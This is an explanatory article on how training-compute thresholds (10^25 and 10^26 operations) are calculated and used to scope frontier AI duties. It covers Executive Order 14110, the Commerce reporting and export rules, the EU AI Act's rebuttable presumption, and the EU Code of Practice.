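# Training-compute thresholds shared across frontier AI laws and codes

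## Training compute and why lawmakers use it to decide who is regulated

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Since 2023, several governments have used it to identify the developers of the most powerful general-purpose models and place special duties on them, such as reporting to an authority or testing for dangerous abilities. These duties apply once a model's training compute passes a stated amount, called a compute threshold. The European Union uses a threshold of 10^25 operations (a one followed by 25 zeros), and American texts use 10^26, which is ten times more.

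### Counting operations

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. FLOP is easily confused with FLOP/s, which stands for floating-point operations per second and measures a chip's speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-review article, likens compute to the distance a car has travelled and chip performance to the car's speed.

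Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, take the example of Nvidia's A100, a chip that can perform 312 trillion operations a second. At that rate, one A100 performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. A developer would need about 53,000 A100s to reach 10^25 operations in a week, and about 530,000 to reach 10^26.

In practice, chips run slower than that because they spend part of their time waiting for data or for other calculations to finish. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, including Heim, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, puts the share of peak speed that language-model training achieves at between 20% and 60%. So one way to estimate training compute is to multiply the number of chips, their peak speed, the time they ran and the share of peak speed they achieved.

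The other way needs no knowledge of the hardware. A language model consists of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training tunes, and it learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a dense model every parameter takes part in processing every token. For such a model, with N parameters and D training tokens, the compute C is roughly

C ≈ 6 × N × D

The six is the approximate number of operations training takes per parameter for each token. To predict the next token, the model multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the product to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter. Training then compares the prediction with the real text and works backwards through the model. This takes about twice as much computation, with two operations per parameter to carry the error back through the layers and two to find how the parameter should change. *Scaling Laws for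 Neural Language Models* (2020) set out the estimate in this form. The estimate leaves out some computation that grows with the length of the passage the model processes at once, but this amount is small unless the passages are very long.

Researchers still use the formula. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies it to a list of openly available models. Two of them show why parameter count alone would be a poor guide to training compute. A model from Meta's Llama family and Qwen3-8B each have 8 billion parameters, but the Llama model trained on 15 trillion tokens, for a total of 7.2 × 10^23 operations, while Qwen3-8B trained on 36 trillion, for a total of 1.7 × 10^24, more than twice as much. For mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network, N is the number of parameters active on each token, so a very large one can have a modest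 total.

### A worked example

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is a convenient case because it is dense and Meta published the inputs, something developers seldom do. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

Meta reports the same figure in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The model's training compute is therefore nearly four times the European threshold and well under half the American one. Because the model dates from 2024, it only illustrates the arithmetic and doesn't indicate what developers train today.

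Two checks suggest that this estimate is roughly right. Erben and colleagues repeated the calculation with a more detailed method, which accounts for the long passages in part of Meta's training data, and got 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%. The second check is how long the training would have taken. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak of about 10^15 operations a second. At 40% of peak speed, the middle of the usual range, they would need about 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations. This is within the two to four months that Erben and colleagues give as the normal length of a large training run.

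Where outsiders have to guess some of the inputs, the two methods can differ by up to a factor of two. This difference matters mainly for models close to a threshold. The European and American thresholds are a factor of ten apart, and the compute behind notable models had been doubling about every six months when Heim and Koessler wrote, so a factor-of-two error equals about half a year of growth. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept both methods.

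### What a scoping test has to do

A law that puts special duties on only some developers needs a scoping test, a rule that decides which models or companies it binds. This test is usually a threshold, which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a set value and applies more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. Thresholds are common in other fields of law. American banks with $250 billion or more in assets face closer supervision by the Federal Reserve, and the EU's Digital Services Act places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

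A test for who is regulated has to identify, at least roughly, the cases that concern lawmakers. Developers have to know the result early enough to comply, and someone else should be able to check it. Drawing on New York's experience with an earlier AI rule, Bommasani and colleagues warn that a policy may fail through "widespread null compliance" if the regulated companies alone decide whether it covers them.

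Heim and Koessler break the design of such a law into five questions:

1. Which risks should the law counter?
2. Which models could pose them?
3. Which metric corresponds to the features of those models?
4. At what value of the metric do the risks begin?
5. What must the developer of a model above that value do?

"10^26 operations" is an answer to the third and fourth of these questions. Judging whether it is a good answer requires a view on the others, especially on how heavy the duties are.

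Scoping tests also differ in whether they measure the model or the company. Compute thresholds, capability tests and cost tests apply to the model. A capability test might measure how well a model finds security holes in software, and a cost test measures the money spent on the computation that trained it. A revenue test measures the company's income, and a spending test measures everything the company spends on AI development.

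Under a test of the model, a small firm with one very large model has duties, while a giant corporation that trains only small models has none. A test of company size reverses this. Bommasani and colleagues advise against generic company tests for this reason. They point to DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of influential models with a small organisation, and note that even OpenAI and Anthropic may look small by conventional measures such as headcount. They add that a test of company size would bring in large firms from other industries that are only experimenting with AI. The American state laws combine the two kinds of test, putting their heaviest duties on developers that exceed both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold.

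Bommasani and colleagues classify thresholds slightly differently, by developer, cost, model and impact (the number of users, for instance). They put training compute under cost because computation is a resource that the developer spends. The difference is partly one of labels, since the duties still apply to a particular model. But putting compute under cost makes clear that it measures what went into a model, and the case for compute thresholds has to show how that relates to what the model can do.

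### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler link training compute to risk through model performance. More training compute goes with lower prediction error, a regularity researchers call a scaling law. Erben and colleagues reproduce a chart of 231 language models in which larger training runs reach lower error. Lower error tends to go with better performance on practical tasks. More capable models can do more harm when misused, and their failures do more damage because more people rely on them.

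Each of these links is loose, and Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". The link to prediction error is the strongest, and the evidence is weaker for the later ones. Erben and colleagues conceded in 2025 that compute does not reliably predict how a model will do on any single task.

Compute correlates with capability, but a direct test would measure capability much better. The stronger argument for using compute is that a developer knows the approximate total before training starts. It chooses the number of parameters and tokens in advance, and plans both with care because a large run ties up thousands of chips and costs millions of dollars. Capability tests yield their full results only once the model exists, and user numbers are available only after its release. Some duties apply earlier. For example, a rule that a developer must protect a model from theft during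 training needs a metric whose value is known before training ends. The money spent on the run would also meet this requirement, though Bommasani and colleagues consider monetary cost hard to compare between developers.

Training compute can also, in principle, be verified through a third party. A cloud company that rents out chips can see how many a customer used and for how long, without seeing the model's design or its training data. A regulator could therefore check a developer's declaration against the cloud company's records without exposing trade secrets. This is still largely theoretical. Erben and colleagues found it unclear whether the EU AI Act gives anyone the legal authority to demand such records, and a developer that owns its data centres has no cloud provider to supply them.

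Heim and Koessler add that compute is easy to calculate and hard to game. A developer could deliberately lower a model's benchmark score without weakening the model, but it cannot cut compute and keep the same abilities without changing the design or training method. Better methods do allow the same abilities with less compute, but Heim and Koessler class this as ordinary progress, not evasion. The distinction is fair, but it makes little difference to the regulator because the threshold misses the model either way.

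Training runs that use more compute also cost more. By one estimate, based on optimistic assumptions about chip rental prices, a run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million in 2024 and one of 10^26 about $70 million, excluding staff and experiments. A high threshold therefore spares universities and small firms from regulation, at least until chips become cheaper.

Heim and Koessler conclude that compute should serve only as an initial filter, an easy way to set aside the great majority of models and find the few that deserve a closer look. Because compute is a crude metric, they argue, it should trigger light, provisional duties, such as notifying the authorities and evaluating the model. The results of the evaluation should then determine which safeguards the developer must keep, and a developer whose model turns out to be harmless should be free to drop the precautions. They compare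 this approach to that of the US Environmental Protection Agency, which begins a full ecological risk assessment only after a contaminant's concentration passes a screening level.

For a compute filter, missing a dangerous model is a much worse error than catching a harmless one. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold does some unnecessary paperwork and testing, but nobody examines a dangerous model below it more closely unless the law provides another way to cover that model. The case for using compute as a filter therefore depends on few dangerous models falling below the threshold. Whether this is true is an empirical question, and the answer can change as training methods do.

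### What matters and what regulators can measure

Governor Gavin Newsom requested the California Report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier California bill on frontier models. Bommasani and colleagues published it in June 2025. The California Report describes every threshold as imperfect, because most risks rise gradually while a threshold sets a single cutoff, and because a threshold has to use something measurable even when the underlying risk is not. It says useful thresholds "strike pragmatic compromises" between what deserves scrutiny and what officials can measure.

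Their default advice is to start from the purpose of the law. To spare start-ups, a test of headcount or revenue may fit. To prevent the misuse of particular abilities, legislators should look to evaluations of those abilities, and if they fear large-scale disruption, they should look to the number of people who use the model. But practical difficulties favour compute. There is no agreement yet on which risk evaluations to trust, and a developer that releases its model openly may not know how many people use it. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the European Commission likewise accepts in its guidelines that compute is an imperfect proxy but considers it the most appropriate approach for now.

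Heim and Koessler call compute the best tool currently available for the job, but Bommasani and colleagues are less favourable. They advise against using it alone and write that, if legislators use it at all, it may work best as an initial filter, which is also Heim and Koessler's conclusion. Bommasani and colleagues go further in saying that legislators should be able to replace the metric altogether, as well as adjust the threshold as the technology changes.

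Several jurisdictions have written training-compute thresholds into law. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced a threshold of 10^26 operations in October 2023, though President Trump revoked the order in 2025. The EU AI Act set its threshold at 10^25 in 2024. California's SB 53 adopted 10^26 in 2025, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 use it too. Common numbers are convenient because a developer can calculate one total and see which thresholds it crosses in several places. It is unclear whether they also keep regulators using a test that some might otherwise abandon, or whether they persist only because nobody has yet found a better one.

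## The 10^26 figure in Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Much of it told federal agencies to write standards and guidance for AI, but section 4.2 put duties on private companies and used training compute to decide which companies were covered. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* calls this the first living example of a compute threshold. Biden had no new law from Congress to rely on, so he used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president demand information from businesses for national defence.

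### The duties and what triggered them

The main duty applied to companies that were developing a "dual-use foundation model" or showed an intent to develop one. The order defined this as a model with at least tens of billions of parameters, trained on broad data and usable in many contexts. The model also had to perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it did. The order's examples of such tasks included helping non-experts make biological weapons and automating cyberattacks.

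Section 4.2 (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start collecting information from these companies. They had to report their current and planned training runs, how they protected those runs from intruders, who owned and held the model's weights (its trained parameters), and how they secured the weights. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for harmful behaviour. The National Institute of Standards and Technology was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to include any results they already had on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence events, and self-replication.

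This reporting duty did not stop a company from training or releasing a model. It was close to the light, provisional kind of duty that Heim and Koessler think a compute threshold can support.

Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster also had to report its existence, location and computing power, whether or not they trained models on it.

The definition of a dual-use foundation model turns on what the model can do, which a developer can't fully know before training it. Biden therefore told the Commerce Secretary to define technical conditions for the models and clusters that companies had to report, in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, and to update them regularly. "Until such technical conditions are defined", the reporting duties applied to:

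- any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations;
- any model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, with more than 10^23 operations;
- any cluster housed in a single data centre, with connections faster than 100 gigabits a second and a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations a second.

All of these figures were stopgaps. The order's lasting rule was that the Commerce Secretary would choose the conditions and keep revising them.

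The biological threshold was a thousand times lower than the general one. *The AI Executive Order*, an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10^23 operations to train. A biological model trained with a third of that compute would have exceeded the biological threshold, while GPT-3 used less than 1/300 of the compute needed to reach the general one.

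The cluster condition is based on speed, while the general threshold is a total number of operations. A cluster with a maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second, running at 40% of that speed, needs about 29 days to perform 10^26 operations. In effect, owners had to report a cluster if it could train a threshold-sized model in about a month. Some press coverage confused the two measures and gave the model threshold as 10^26 operations per second, which is a million times the speed in the cluster condition.

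Section 4.2 also directed the Commerce Secretary to propose regulations requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be useful for malicious cyber activity. The Secretary was again to determine which models had that potential. Until then, a model counted if it required more than 10^26 operations and was trained on a cluster of the kind described above. The order therefore used the same number as a stand-in for two different judgements, one about broad risks to security, the economy and public health, and the other about foreign cyberattacks.

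### Why 10^26

Section 4.2 contains no explanation of the number. The best evidence of why it was chosen comes from remarks officials made to reporters and experts when the White House released the order. CIO Dive quoted an unnamed senior administration official as saying that the threshold "will not catch any system currently on the market" and was mainly meant for the next generation of models. The official introduced this with "my understanding is", which suggests that others had made the decision.

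The other account is second-hand but more explicit. For *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far*, Henshall (2023) spoke to Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, who had attended a briefing on the order. According to Scharre, an official said the administration had set the threshold so that it would exclude current models but would probably cover the next generation of the most advanced ones.

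According to both accounts, the administration chose 10^26 for its position relative to existing models. Neither official claimed that models become dangerous at 10^26 operations. Scharre told Henshall that experts did not know how to define the models dangerous enough to need these requirements, which would explain why the administration left the definition to the Commerce Secretary and used a placeholder. The officials' remarks don't explain the other figures, since a biological threshold of 10^23 can't have come from the same reasoning about the next generation of general-purpose models.

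Henshall's article for Time supported the officials' claim that no model had yet exceeded the threshold. It cited an estimate by the research organisation Epoch that GPT-4, then the most capable public model, had used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. With training compute doubling about every six months, a fivefold gap closes in about 14 months, so a threshold of 10^26 was a reasonable way to cover the next generation of models without covering existing ones. Scientific American likewise predicted that the rule would apply to the next version of GPT.

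Almost a year later, in September 2024, ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* reported that there was still no publicly available model that met the threshold, though some companies had probably begun to build one. These statements depend on outside estimates where developers kept their training figures private, and they can't rule out an unreleased model above the threshold.

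### Explanations that came later

In March 2024, five months after Biden set the 10^26 threshold, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, estimated the cost of a training run of that size. *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (Clark, 2024) starts from about $70 million for a run on Nvidia's H100 chips and multiplies by 1.5 to allow for bugs and failed runs, for a total of $104 million. With the older A100 chips, the cost was $119 million before that allowance. Clark was calculating what the threshold would mean for developers, and he did not present cost as the reason for it.

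Others have given reasons that connect the number to danger. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a commentary in an AI newsletter, proposes a threshold above GPT-4's compute and below its forecast for GPT-5. It argues that current models cannot design biological weapons, that later ones might, and that such abilities will probably appear first in the models trained with the most compute. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind California's SB 1047, defended the same number in 2024, arguing that developers had already tested existing public models for highly hazardous capabilities, so the law could safely leave them out.

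This argument is better than any that officials are on record as making in October 2023. It gives a reason to set the threshold just above the models that people have already tested, because they lack knowledge of larger ones. The administration may well have had this in mind, but no official makes the full argument in the recorded remarks. The argument also implies that the threshold should move as testers examine larger models, which fits the order's instruction to keep the conditions up to date.

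The source of the number is less clear than the reason for its level. *Artificial Intelligence* (Matheny, 2023), written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee six months before the order, is the closest forerunner. Jason Matheny, then president of RAND, a research institute that advises the US government, suggested using the Defense Production Act to make companies report large clusters, training runs and trained models. He gave more than 10^27 "bit operations" as an example of a large training run. That figure is about 6 × 10^25 ordinary operations if an operation on 16-bit numbers counts as 16 bit operations, or about 1.3 × 10^26 if an operation on 8-bit numbers counts as 8.

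The proposal uses the same legal authority as the order, and its amount is close to the order's. The order's drafters plausibly knew of the proposal, but the similarity doesn't show that they took their number from it. OpenAI and Microsoft had also raised the idea of a compute threshold in May 2023, so the drafters could have got the idea from several sources.

Critics objected that a number chosen in this way had little to do with risk. In a July 2024 paper quoted by ABC News, Sara Hooker, who led the AI company Cohere's research non-profit, argued that there was "no clear scientific support" for using such metrics as a proxy for risk. The officials' remarks do not resolve this objection, but they make the number easier to defend as a temporary way to find out what the largest developers were doing, the only purpose it served in the reporting duty.

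### The proposed reporting rule

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, first collected the information by survey. On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's 90-day deadline, it sent a mandatory questionnaire to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. The threshold therefore had some practical effect, although the bureau treated the answers as confidential.

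On 11 September 2024 the bureau proposed a permanent reporting system in the Federal Register (2024). Companies would notify it every quarter if they had carried out a training run of more than 10^26 operations or planned one within the next six months. The bureau would then send detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. After its last reportable activity, a company would have to confirm every quarter for seven quarters that it had nothing to report. The rule would have covered American companies, including their foreign branches, and anyone located in the United States.

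Because the rule relied on the Defense Production Act, the bureau justified it by citing the defence industry's needs. It argued that the government had to know whether American companies were producing models that military suppliers could use, and whether those models were reliable and safe from attack. It also wanted to prepare for foreign adversaries using such models to develop weapons.

This was the Commerce Department's chance to replace the stopgap, but the bureau proposed the same 10^26 for general-purpose models and offered no new evidence that this was the right level. It did invite comments on the thresholds and promise to update them as technology advanced. In its analysis of the burden on small firms, the bureau noted that the threshold "currently exceeds all or virtually all models in use" and estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and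 clusters. These are good reasons to think the rule would cost little, but they don't show whether it would identify the dangerous models.

Most of the bureau's proposed changes concerned measurement. It specified that multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third counts as two operations, the convention behind the factor of six in the usual estimate of training compute. It also defined training to include fine-tuning, which adapts a model after its main training run. It left biological models above 10^23 operations to a separate survey.

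For clusters, the bureau raised the connection speed from 100 to 300 gigabits a second and dropped the condition that all the machines sit in one data centre. It also specified that the maximum speed of 10^20 operations a second was "without sparsity", a point the order had left open. Chip makers sometimes advertise a doubled speed that assumes the chip can skip half of the numbers because they are zeros. Clark gives the H100's advertised speed with 8-bit numbers as 3,958 trillion operations a second with sparsity and half that without, so a cluster would reach the threshold with about 25,000 chips on the first figure and about 50,000 on the second.

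The rule appears never to have taken effect. The AI policy database entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (AGORA, 2024) lists it as a proposal not yet finalised, based on a copy from November 2024. The executive order behind the rule was revoked two months later.

### The export rule and the end of the order

The Commerce Department used the 10^26 figure again before Biden left office. On 13 January 2025, it announced a broad rule on exports of advanced chips and AI models. The rule required a licence to export the weights of a closed model (one whose developer keeps the weights private) if training had taken more than 10^26 operations (summarised by the law firm Mintz, 2025).

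A licence requirement is a much heavier duty than a quarterly notification, since the government can refuse the licence. The figure, first used to trigger reports, was now a factor in what a company could export. In May 2025, shortly before most of the rule's requirements were due to apply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The order had been in force for less than 15 months, and the interim figure of 10^26 was the only general threshold it set. The revocation ended the Commerce Secretary's duty to collect the reports and revise the threshold, but it left in place the Defense Production Act, the legal basis for asking companies for such information.

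Some writers still treat the order as a successful trial. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues it showed that compute-based reporting is administratively workable and that reporting by cloud companies is feasible in practice. The bureau's survey gives the first claim some support, but one confidential survey of a few companies is a small test. The second claim is too strong because, for cloud companies, the order only directed the Commerce Secretary to propose regulations.

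California's SB 1047, introduced in February 2024, copied the 10^26 figure and the phrase "integer or floating-point operations" from Executive Order 14110. The later laws in California, New York and Illinois kept the figure after the order was revoked. Biden had meant it to apply only until the Commerce Secretary chose a better one, but the Secretary's duty to do so ended with the revocation. Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, which the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* summarises, instead relies on a classified threshold for cyber capabilities, according to Transformer's *Trump's AI executive order was inevitable*.

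## The 10^25 presumption in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is among the most capable, but its developer may try to show that it isn't. This threshold has a weaker effect than the one in President Biden's order, which required companies to report any model above 10^26 operations, whatever it could do.

### The two conditions in Article 51

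The Act's rules for general-purpose AI models apply to "providers", roughly the companies that develop such models and put them on the EU market. Every provider must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, and most must also document the model in detail. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider of a model with systemic risk must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from attack. These additional duties apply even if the model is released under an open-source licence.

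Article 51 determines which models have systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 51* page gives the text as it stood in July 2026, and the rule has three parts:

1. A model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which regulators are to judge with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks.
2. A model also has systemic risk if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those in part 1, having regard to the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act.
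3. If the total computation used to train a model exceeds 10^25 operations, the law presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities.

The third part is a rule of evidence for the first, not a separate ground for regulation, so the legal test is still what the model can do.

The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", so the standard rises as those models improve. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) confirm that the Commission has no fixed level of capability in mind. The compute threshold, however, stays at 10^25 until the Commission amends it.

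Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act makes the uncertainty about systemic risk part of the law, as a flexible and uncertain legal category, instead of resolving it. The presumption reduces some of this uncertainty, because a developer can estimate its training compute in advance. The uncertainty remains for developers that want to contest the presumption and for those whose models are just below 10^25.

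### Notification and rebuttal

According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that its model will meet it. Because providers allocate computing resources in advance, they usually learn this before the model meets the condition. The Commission therefore expects them to estimate total training compute before the main training run begins, and to notify it then if the estimate is above 10^25. A provider whose estimate is lower should keep tracking the total, since later training may take the model over the threshold. The notification must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain how the provider arrived at it.

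The classification is a rebuttable presumption, meaning that it holds unless the provider shows that it should not. A provider that disagrees may send its arguments with the notification. Article 52 requires it to demonstrate that, because of its specific characteristics, the model "exceptionally" does not present systemic risks.

The European Commission describes two ways to make the case:

- The provider can argue that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. It should submit benchmark results or, if the model is unfinished, forecasts of them. The Commission also strongly advises it to describe the model's design, size, training data and expected use of tools.
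- The provider can accept that the model has high-impact capabilities and argue that it still presents no systemic risk. Safeguards do not help here. In the Commission's view, a model that is safe only because of its safeguards still poses the risk, and the provider has to keep managing it.

The provider bears the burden of proof. To rebut the presumption of high-impact capabilities, it must substantiate its arguments well enough to call the presumption "manifestly" into question. The Commission will consider how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold, along with benchmark scores and anything else that bears on the model's abilities. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision and give it a chance to respond.

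The provider's duties apply from the moment the model meets the condition until the Commission tells the provider that it has accepted its arguments. Even after acceptance, the provider must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially, and the Commission may later classify the model as a systemic risk on other grounds.

### Designation below the threshold

The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk, whatever its training compute. It can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who support the Act's enforcement. In making the decision, the Commission considers the criteria in Annex XIII, which it has the power to update.

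A designation can be based on a model's impact as well as its capabilities. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes risks that arise from a model's reach in the EU market, so a widely used model might qualify even if it is less capable than the leading ones. A question-and-answer page from the European Commission similarly describes systemic risks as coming from the most advanced models at any given time or from other models with an equivalent impact.

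The provider's duties begin when the Commission informs it of the designation. After six months, the provider can ask for a reassessment, but it must give objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since the designation. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

The Commission can also use designation as a remedy when a provider fails to notify it as required. In that case, the duties apply from when the model met the condition, and the provider may also face a fine.

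### How a presumption differs from a definition

The EU AI Act's 10^25 presumption determines who bears the burden of proof about a model's capabilities. California's SB 53, by contrast, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, so evidence about what a model can do doesn't affect whether the law covers it.

The first model took 2 × 10^25 operations to train and performs poorly. Its developer has to notify the Commission and begin complying, but because the Act treats 10^25 as a presumption and not a definition, the developer can submit the poor results and ask for an exemption. It would have a reasonable case, since the compute is only twice the threshold and the test is whether the model matches the most advanced ones, not whether it is useful.

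The timing could still cause trouble. A developer must notify the Commission when it learns that its model will exceed 10^25, typically before training, and Article 52 provides for arguments to accompany the notification. A developer that expects a weak model can submit a forecast then, but there is no explicit procedure for a developer to argue later that its model turned out weaker than expected. The right to a reassessment every six months belongs to providers of models that the Commission has designated. The Act does not oblige the Commission to consider a later argument from other providers, though it might well do so.

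The second model was trained with 8 × 10^24 operations and performs as well as the best models available. If the 10^25 threshold were a definition rather than a presumption, it would exclude this model, however dangerous the model was. The Act can still cover it, though the text can be read in two ways as to how.

On a literal reading of Article 51, a model with high-impact capabilities has systemic risk even if its training compute is below the 10^25 threshold. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the extra duties start as soon as the model has those capabilities, without a Commission decision. Under the same guidelines, however, only compute triggers the duty to notify until the Commission adopts further rules. The developer could therefore have all the safety duties of a systemic-risk provider but no duty to tell anyone that it has such a model.

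In practice, designation is the more likely route. The European Commission describes it as the provision for models that may pose systemic risks without meeting the compute threshold. The Commission or the scientific panel would first have to notice the model, and the Commission would then have to show that its capabilities or impact were equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Until then, the developer could plausibly act as if the extra duties did not apply.

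The presumption makes it easier to correct the classification of a weak model above 10^25 than that of a strong model below it. The weak model's developer has a strong reason to start the process and holds all the evidence. Missing a strong model is the worse error, but its developer has little reason to come forward, and officials have to find the evidence themselves. Article 51 gives the EU a legal way to correct that error, which a plain definition would not, but using it well depends on how much the Commission knows about models below 10^25.

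A developer can apply a definition alone and with certainty, and the regulator does not need staff who can judge whether one model is as capable as another. The Act keeps some of this certainty. A developer above 10^25 knows that it must notify and comply while the Commission considers any objection, so for those first weeks or months the presumption works almost exactly like a definition.

The Commission may find it harder to accept rebuttals only "exceptionally" as the frontier advances. When a threshold is close to the frontier, few models above it will be much weaker than the most advanced ones, so successful rebuttals should be rare. If the frontier moves well beyond 10^25 and the threshold stays the same, more and more models will exceed it without matching the most advanced ones. Their developers would then have good arguments under the Act's definition, and the Commission would have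 to accept many exceptions, reject arguments with some merit, or raise the threshold.

### How 10^25 entered the Act

The Commission's April 2021 proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models. After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, the European Parliament pressed for them, and in June 2023 it adopted a position that put duties on the developers of all "foundation models", the term then in use. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for these models, preferring codes of conduct.

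The compromise had two tiers, with fairly light duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for the most powerful. Governments that wanted to protect smaller European developers found this easier to accept, but it required a line between the tiers. Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states set that line at 10^25 in the talks that produced a political agreement on 8 December 2023, less than six weeks after Biden signed his order.

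At the time, the Commission expected the threshold to catch OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google DeepMind's Gemini, which Google had announced that same week. GPT-4's estimated training compute was about twice the threshold. The American officials had wanted to leave existing models out, while the European negotiators wanted to include the leading ones. This difference is enough to explain why the EU's threshold is ten times lower, even if the two sides agreed on the level at which models become dangerous.

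The Act gives no calculation for 10^25. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, justify compute as a relevant measure of capability but don't explain the value chosen. Like 10^26, the number seems to have been chosen for its position relative to known models. The European negotiators may have borrowed the idea of using a power of ten from the American order, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

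The text that the member states' ambassadors endorsed on 2 February 2024 already contained the rebuttal procedure. It required providers to give notice within two weeks and allowed them to argue against classification, in nearly the same words as the final Article 52.

### The separate 10^23 indication

The Commission's July 2025 guidelines give a second, much lower compute figure to help determine whether a model is general-purpose, and therefore whether its provider has even the basic duties. The Act describes general-purpose models as showing "significant generality" and being able to perform a wide range of tasks competently, but gives developers no simple way to check this.

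Under the European Commission's "indicative criterion", a model should count as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language (as text or audio) or turn text into images or video. Language matters because it lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason more than any other type of output does.

The 10^23 figure is based on a recital in the Act, which suggests that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general. The Commission converted this into compute by estimating how many operations it took to train each of eight unnamed models with between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters. The estimates run from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23, so 10^23 is near the bottom of the range. An earlier draft used a different value and included several models below 10^23 among its reference examples.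 The Commission dropped those models because universities and non-profits had trained them purely for research, and it thought them unrepresentative of what the Act should cover.

This origin is better documented than that of 10^25, but it shows only how much computation typically went into a model of about a billion parameters in 2025, not that generality begins at that size.

The guidelines acknowledge that the criterion can be wrong in both directions. A model trained with 10^24 operations that can only transcribe speech meets both parts of the test, because it produces text, but it is not a general-purpose model. A model trained with less than 10^23 operations fails the test but is still general-purpose if it can do a wide range of tasks. A chess program trained with 10^24 operations also fails the test, and it is correctly excluded because it is outside the Act's definition.

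The 10^23 criterion has less legal force than the 10^25 presumption because it appears only in the Commission's guidelines, which do not bind providers and which the EU's Court of Justice could overrule. The guidelines describe how the Commission will interpret the Act when enforcing it. The 10^25 presumption is in the Act itself, along with a notification deadline and a procedure for objections. The 10^23 threshold for biological models in Biden's order had a different purpose, and the matching number appears to be a coincidence.

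### The Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice turns the Act's broad duties into specific measures. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an Arabic-language news report, describes it as a voluntary tool that independent experts drafted and the EU published on 10 July 2025. Two of its chapters, on transparency and copyright, cover general-purpose models in general. The third, on safety and security, is for providers with systemic-risk duties.

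The code was meant to follow the Act's division from the start. In a consultation paper available through the think tank Open Future (2025), the Commission planned separate commitments for the most advanced models that may pose systemic risk. Article 51 therefore determines which companies the safety chapter concerns. If the Commission raised the threshold, accepted a developer's rebuttal or designated a smaller model, the companies that need the chapter would change without any edit to the code.

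Providers in that group have duties that go well beyond testing a model, and the chapter's Commitment 8 covers how they organise themselves. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a provider has to decide who oversees systemic risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors its management, and who provides assurance that the arrangements work. It must give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and it must promote a healthy risk culture. A developer would normally take on these duties because of its estimate, made before training, of how many arithmetic operations the training would require.

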